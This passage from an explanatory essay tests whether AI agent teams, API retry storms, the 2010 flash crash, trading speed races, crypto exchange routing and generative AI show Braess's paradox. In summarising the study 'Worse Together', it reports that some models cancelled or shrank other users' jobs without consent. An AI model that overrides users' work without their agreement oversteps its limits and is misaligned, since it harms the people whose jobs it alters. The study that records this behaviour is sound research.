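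Whether these additions helped depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Below about 0.5, coin-flipping caused the least overload. Above that, the two most elaborate versions did better, with almost no overload. Johnson found a similar turning point with 11 and 15 agents. He attributes it to the size of the groups that form. Seven agents typically split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent on its own. If all three agents in a bloc make requests at once, they overload a resource with two units but not one with four.

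The "intelligence" in Johnson's title mostly refers to these added features, since he did not compare weaker models with much stronger ones. The coin also has an advantage because its probability makes average demand equal to capacity. His claim that more capable models do worse therefore depends mainly on the experiment with Mori, which had few agents and imperfect controls.

Neither study added a route, but Johnson varied the capacity, and increasing it did not leave every agent worse off. More capacity greatly reduced overload among the agents that learned. Agents that followed their model's prediction won less often at middling capacities than at very low ones, but those that did the opposite won slightly more often. With only one unit of capacity, the followers in the most elaborate version won 84.2% of the time, while the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. They won mostly by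 holding back, so they benefited from the overload.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested newer models on tasks closer to ordinary office work. It compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users' requests competed for a limited resource. The settings were a budget of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), a queue for adding code to a software project before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. The study covered 77 scenarios, with up to five models and usually 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario.

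Teams did worse in all four settings, even when their agents could message each other. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the token budget and the code queue, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

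| Shared resource | Model | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Token budget | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Code queue | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

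Selfish overuse explains little of this, because many agents with the token budget did nothing at all. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted dropped from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The opposite problem occurs on a Braess network, where too many agents use the same links.

OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, probably because an agent was at least setting priorities.

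Most of the fixes that worked made instructions and responsibilities clearer. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent, though the largest teams did not. In the code queue, they gave every agent the release manager's priority order and had a lead drop the last item, which raised the result to 97% for both models. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priority order alone.

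In the clinic, agents had often offered urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, or a later date. Paliskara and colleagues told them to stop doing this, to use information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's results without those instructions. For group orders, they had the ordering system block an agent from placing the order until the agent had read its messages. This fixed more failed orders than running them again did.

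These fixes would not remove Braess's paradox. On the eighteen-agent network, each agent already makes the best choice for its user, so telling agents to serve their users more carefully would leave them all on the bridge. The teams in *Worse Together* were often failing their own users, and better instructions corrected that. The paper's main comparison also fails the first part of the test, because it changes the number of decision-makers without adding an option or capacity.

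Paliskara and colleagues did test the effect of adding one option, messaging, by running some teams without it. With the token budget, messaging raised the Opus 5 teams' result from 7% to 30%. In the clinic, where agents could already share information through patient notes, it lowered their success from 81.0% to 69.5% in the runs that allow a direct comparison. For Qwen3.8-max, success fell from 80.9% to 76.5%.

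Here an extra option did lead to a worse result, but there is no evidence that every patient was worse off or that the agents had reached an equilibrium. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success to 95.3% even though they could still send messages, so the option, unlike the bridge, didn't lock them into the poor result.

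## API overload and the 2010 flash crash

Outside experiments, AI agents mostly encounter congestion when they rent computing time or call an API, an interface through which one program uses another's service. Many of these choices can't produce Braess's paradox. An agent that needs a translation and picks one of five providers joins one of five queues, and adding a sixth harms nobody as long as each user accounts for a small share of the traffic.

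Tasks that chain several congested services don't have this protection. If two vendors each sell a search followed by a summary, letting agents search with one and summarize with the other can add a bridge like the one between the two pipelines in the earlier example.

Large operators that shift load between pools of computers can also lose the protection, as Kameda's two sites did when each sent jobs to the other's queue. Both arrangements are easy to imagine in commercial computing, but nobody seems to have documented either causing this kind of harm in a live service.

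### Usage limits and automatic retries

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on subscriptions to its Claude models, starting at the end of August. It said some customers were running Claude Code, its programming agent, around the clock, and it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so an extra hour of agent time cost them nothing even when it used capacity that others wanted. This is ordinary overuse of a shared resource. Claude Code was an added option, but its heaviest users clearly gained from it, so the case fails the last part of the three-part test.

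Retries can also keep a service overloaded after a brief fault, even though it has enough capacity for the original requests. Most software that calls an API tries again if it gets no answer. Suppose a service can process 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. A fault creates a backlog, and answers start to arrive after the callers have given up. If each caller makes four attempts, the service receives 320 requests per second and uses its capacity on requests that callers have already abandoned. The usual remedy is for callers to wait longer after each failure.

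Amazon described a case of this in its account of the outage at its cloud business on 7 December 2021. An automated attempt to add capacity to one service set off a surge of connections from other programs inside Amazon's network. The surge overwhelmed the devices linking two parts of that network, and the resulting delays led to more retries, which kept the devices congested. A hidden fault stopped the programs from backing off as they should. The devices took almost seven hours to recover fully.

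This outage resembles the paradox more than most do, because it began with an attempt to add capacity. But the programs were malfunctioning, and Amazon could keep the extra capacity without the harm by repairing their retry behaviour. On the eighteen-agent network, there is no fault to repair because every agent is already working correctly.

### Cheaper access to government services

AI can also overload a service by making it easier to use. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions. They started with 2,288 candidate services and kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 of the cases.

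In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was people using language models to write legally sophisticated text cheaply, usually while handling the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, for example, blame AI-generated claims for much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

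If AI is responsible for the rise in applications, demand has grown because applying has become easier. In Braess's paradox, the added link makes the trip worse, so fewer people take it. The rise in applications suggests that applying has become more worthwhile, at least for newcomers, once we count the effort they save. Earlier applicants may have to wait longer, but they would be the only ones who lose.

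The cases where requests became more complex but not more numerous, 34 by the paper's counts, are harder to judge. If every claimant files a longer document because it might help their own case, the court could slow down so much that they are all worse off. The writing tool would then be the added option in Braess's paradox. There is no evidence that this has happened, and claimants also save the labour of writing.

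Governments had made access harder in 14 of the 84 cases. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on their network address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Unlike closing the bridge, which helps all eighteen agents, fees keep some people from a service that would benefit them. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers especially deter poorer and less digitally skilled applicants.

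### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the 2010 flash crash, US share prices plunged and rebounded within about 36 minutes, and automated trading played a large part. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite research on the crash when they warn that errors could compound in networks of AI agents.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of trading records for individual accounts.

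According to the regulators, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm New York time to hedge shares it already owned. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and there were fewer buyers than normal. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding large positions, were among the first to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts and found that their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Even including slower traders whose business was also buying and reselling within the day, the total stayed below 6,000. These traders could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, so they soon had to resell what they had bought.

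High-frequency traders often passed the contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, the regulators reported. These trades mattered because the selling program's pace depended on trading volume. In an earlier version of the paper, revised in 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues report that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier that day. A program that sells 9% of volume sells eight times as fast when volume rises eightfold, even if many of the trades are the same contracts changing hands.

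By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Other traders had bought futures and sold shares against them, which spread the selling to the stock market. At 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The E-mini's price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices.

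CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, responded that the 75,000-contract sale was genuine hedging and that the exchange's safeguards had worked as designed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. In the earlier version of their paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at the best prices. The two findings are compatible, because a strategy that does little harm on a calm day can speed up a fall that has already started.

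### Why the crash fails the test

Nobody added an option or any capacity just before the crash. The E-mini had traded electronically since 1997, and the same high-frequency accounts had been active on the previous days. Automated trading itself could count as the addition, but testing that would require comparing markets with and without it over long periods. A half-hour crash provides little evidence for that comparison.

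The market also wasn't in equilibrium. On the eighteen-agent network, the harm lasts as long as the bridge is open. During the crash, each wave of selling changed what other traders wanted to do, and the E-mini was back near its old price by 3:08. Hammond and colleagues classify feedback loops like this as "destabilising dynamics" and social dilemmas, in which self-interested choices leave a group worse off, as "conflict".

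Some traders also gained. An E-mini contract was worth about $50,000, so a trader who bought one at the lowest price and sold it 23 minutes later made roughly $3,200.

A better argument for calling it Braess's paradox starts from the five-second pause. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but they could not trade until an auction set a new opening price. The exchange had removed the option of trading immediately, and the market seemed to improve, much as the eighteen agents would do better if someone closed the bridge. The 2014 version of the paper supports part of this argument. It recommends short pauses because they make traders coordinate their offers instead of trying to trade ahead of one another.

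But the exchange restored immediate trading after five seconds, and prices kept recovering. If immediate trading had caused the harm as the bridge did, the harm should have returned with it, because the eighteen agents would go straight back to a reopened bridge. The pause probably helped by interrupting the feedback loop and giving buyers time to respond to the low price. Even that is hard to prove from one crash, since we can't see what would have happened without the pause.

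### The race for trading speed

Traders in these markets always try to trade ahead of one another, and this is closer to Braess's paradox than the crash is. When news raises the price of a future in Chicago, related offers in New York are out of date for a few milliseconds. The fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer. Trading records from the three days before the crash fit this account. When high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher over the following 20 seconds.

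Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that this leads to a wasteful race. One of their examples is a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for data from 16 to 13 thousandths of a second. Suppose two equally fast firms split profits of 10, and each can buy a faster connection for 3. If only one firm buys it, that firm gets all 10 and keeps 7, while its rival gets nothing. The rival therefore buys it too. They then split the 10 equally again, but each keeps only 2 after paying for the connection, down from 5.

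This example passes the three-part test because someone added an option, both firms acted in their own interest, and both lost. Budish and his co-authors call the race a prisoner's dilemma. That name is more precise because the loss comes from what the firms spend, and no shared link becomes congested. The earlier results about network layouts and harmful ranges of demand therefore don't apply.

Real trading races are less symmetrical. In 2022, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used London Stock Exchange records to estimate that these races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Fast firms compete for this money, which comes from other investors through worse prices. The estimate doesn't show how much of the money the firms spend on speed. A firm that stays ahead of its rivals may keep a good part of it, so we can't assume that every firm would be better off without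 the race.

### Routing trades through linked exchanges

Some cryptocurrency markets have the same layout as Braess's roads. Their automated exchanges each hold reserves of two tokens and set prices by a formula. The rate usually gets worse as more people trade in the same direction, just as a road gets slower with more traffic. A trader who wants to turn token A into token B can go through a third token, so the exchanges form a network.

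*Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value I* (Kulkarni, Diamandis and Chitra, 2022) gives an example in which a very large number of tiny traders together exchange one unit of A for B. There are two routes, each with two exchanges. Half of the trade takes each route, and the traders receive 1.414 units of B in total. The paper then adds a middle exchange between the two routes. The route through it offers the best rate even when all the trade uses it, so everyone takes it and the total falls. Every route in use gives the same rate in equilibrium, so every trader receives less than before.

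The size of the loss depends on the pricing formulas. Suppose the first exchange on one route and the last exchange on the other each pay out the square root of what they receive, while the other two swap tokens one for one. Half a unit on each route produces about 0.707, for the same total of 1.414. The middle exchange in the paper has reserves of 1 and 2, so it pays 2*x*/(1 + *x*) for an input of *x*. If the whole unit goes through the middle, each of the three exchanges on that route receives 1 and pays out 1. The traders end up with 1 unit of B, a loss of 29%. A trader who switched to an old route would also get a rate of 1, so nobody has a reason to leave.

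This is Braess's paradox for the traders, but it is less clear whether it is for the market as a whole. Unlike time lost in traffic, the tokens the traders miss out on remain in the exchanges' reserves, where they benefit either the owners of the reserves or whoever next exploits the distorted prices.

The example also depends on traders choosing separately and being too small to move prices alone. Kulkarni and colleagues call it a toy example and say a model with larger traders may be more appropriate. A program that splits one large trade across several exchanges accounts for how each part worsens the rate for the others, so it behaves like an operator. An AI agent placing small trades for one customer would be closer to the traders in the example. The paper gives no evidence of how often real exchanges have the layout and prices the example requires.

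Kulkarni and colleagues were mainly interested in sandwich attacks, in which an attacker sees a pending trade, buys first to push up the price, and sells after the trade has gone through at the worse rate. Traders limit the damage by setting the worst rate they will accept. As they tolerate worse rates, the attacks make the middle exchange less attractive, like a toll that goes to the attacker. Traders move back to the old routes, and their total rises towards 1.414 again.

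The paper's simpler example has two exchanges side by side. One swaps A for B at a fixed rate of one for one. The other starts at a better rate that worsens with use, so the average is also one for one if all the trade goes there. Self-interested traders all choose the second exchange and receive 1 unit in total, although the best split would give them 1.17. They would also receive 1 if the second exchange didn't exist. Competition uses up the whole benefit of the second exchange but leaves no one worse off, as we would expect when users only choose from a list.

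### A "Braess's paradox of generative AI"

In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) apply the name to a case where the added option is the AI itself. They model competition between a generative AI service and a platform where people help one another, such as the programming site Stack Overflow. The platform becomes more useful as more people take part (a network effect), so users who switch to the AI make it less useful for those who remain. They show that all users can end up worse off than if the AI didn't exist.

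That outcome has the same three parts as Braess's paradox, but the harm comes from too few people using the old platform. On a congested network, by contrast, users who leave a route make it better for those who stay. The authors reasonably call their result an analogue of the paradox. The result shows that such a loss is possible in their model, and they derive conditions under which a regulator could ensure that the AI benefits society.
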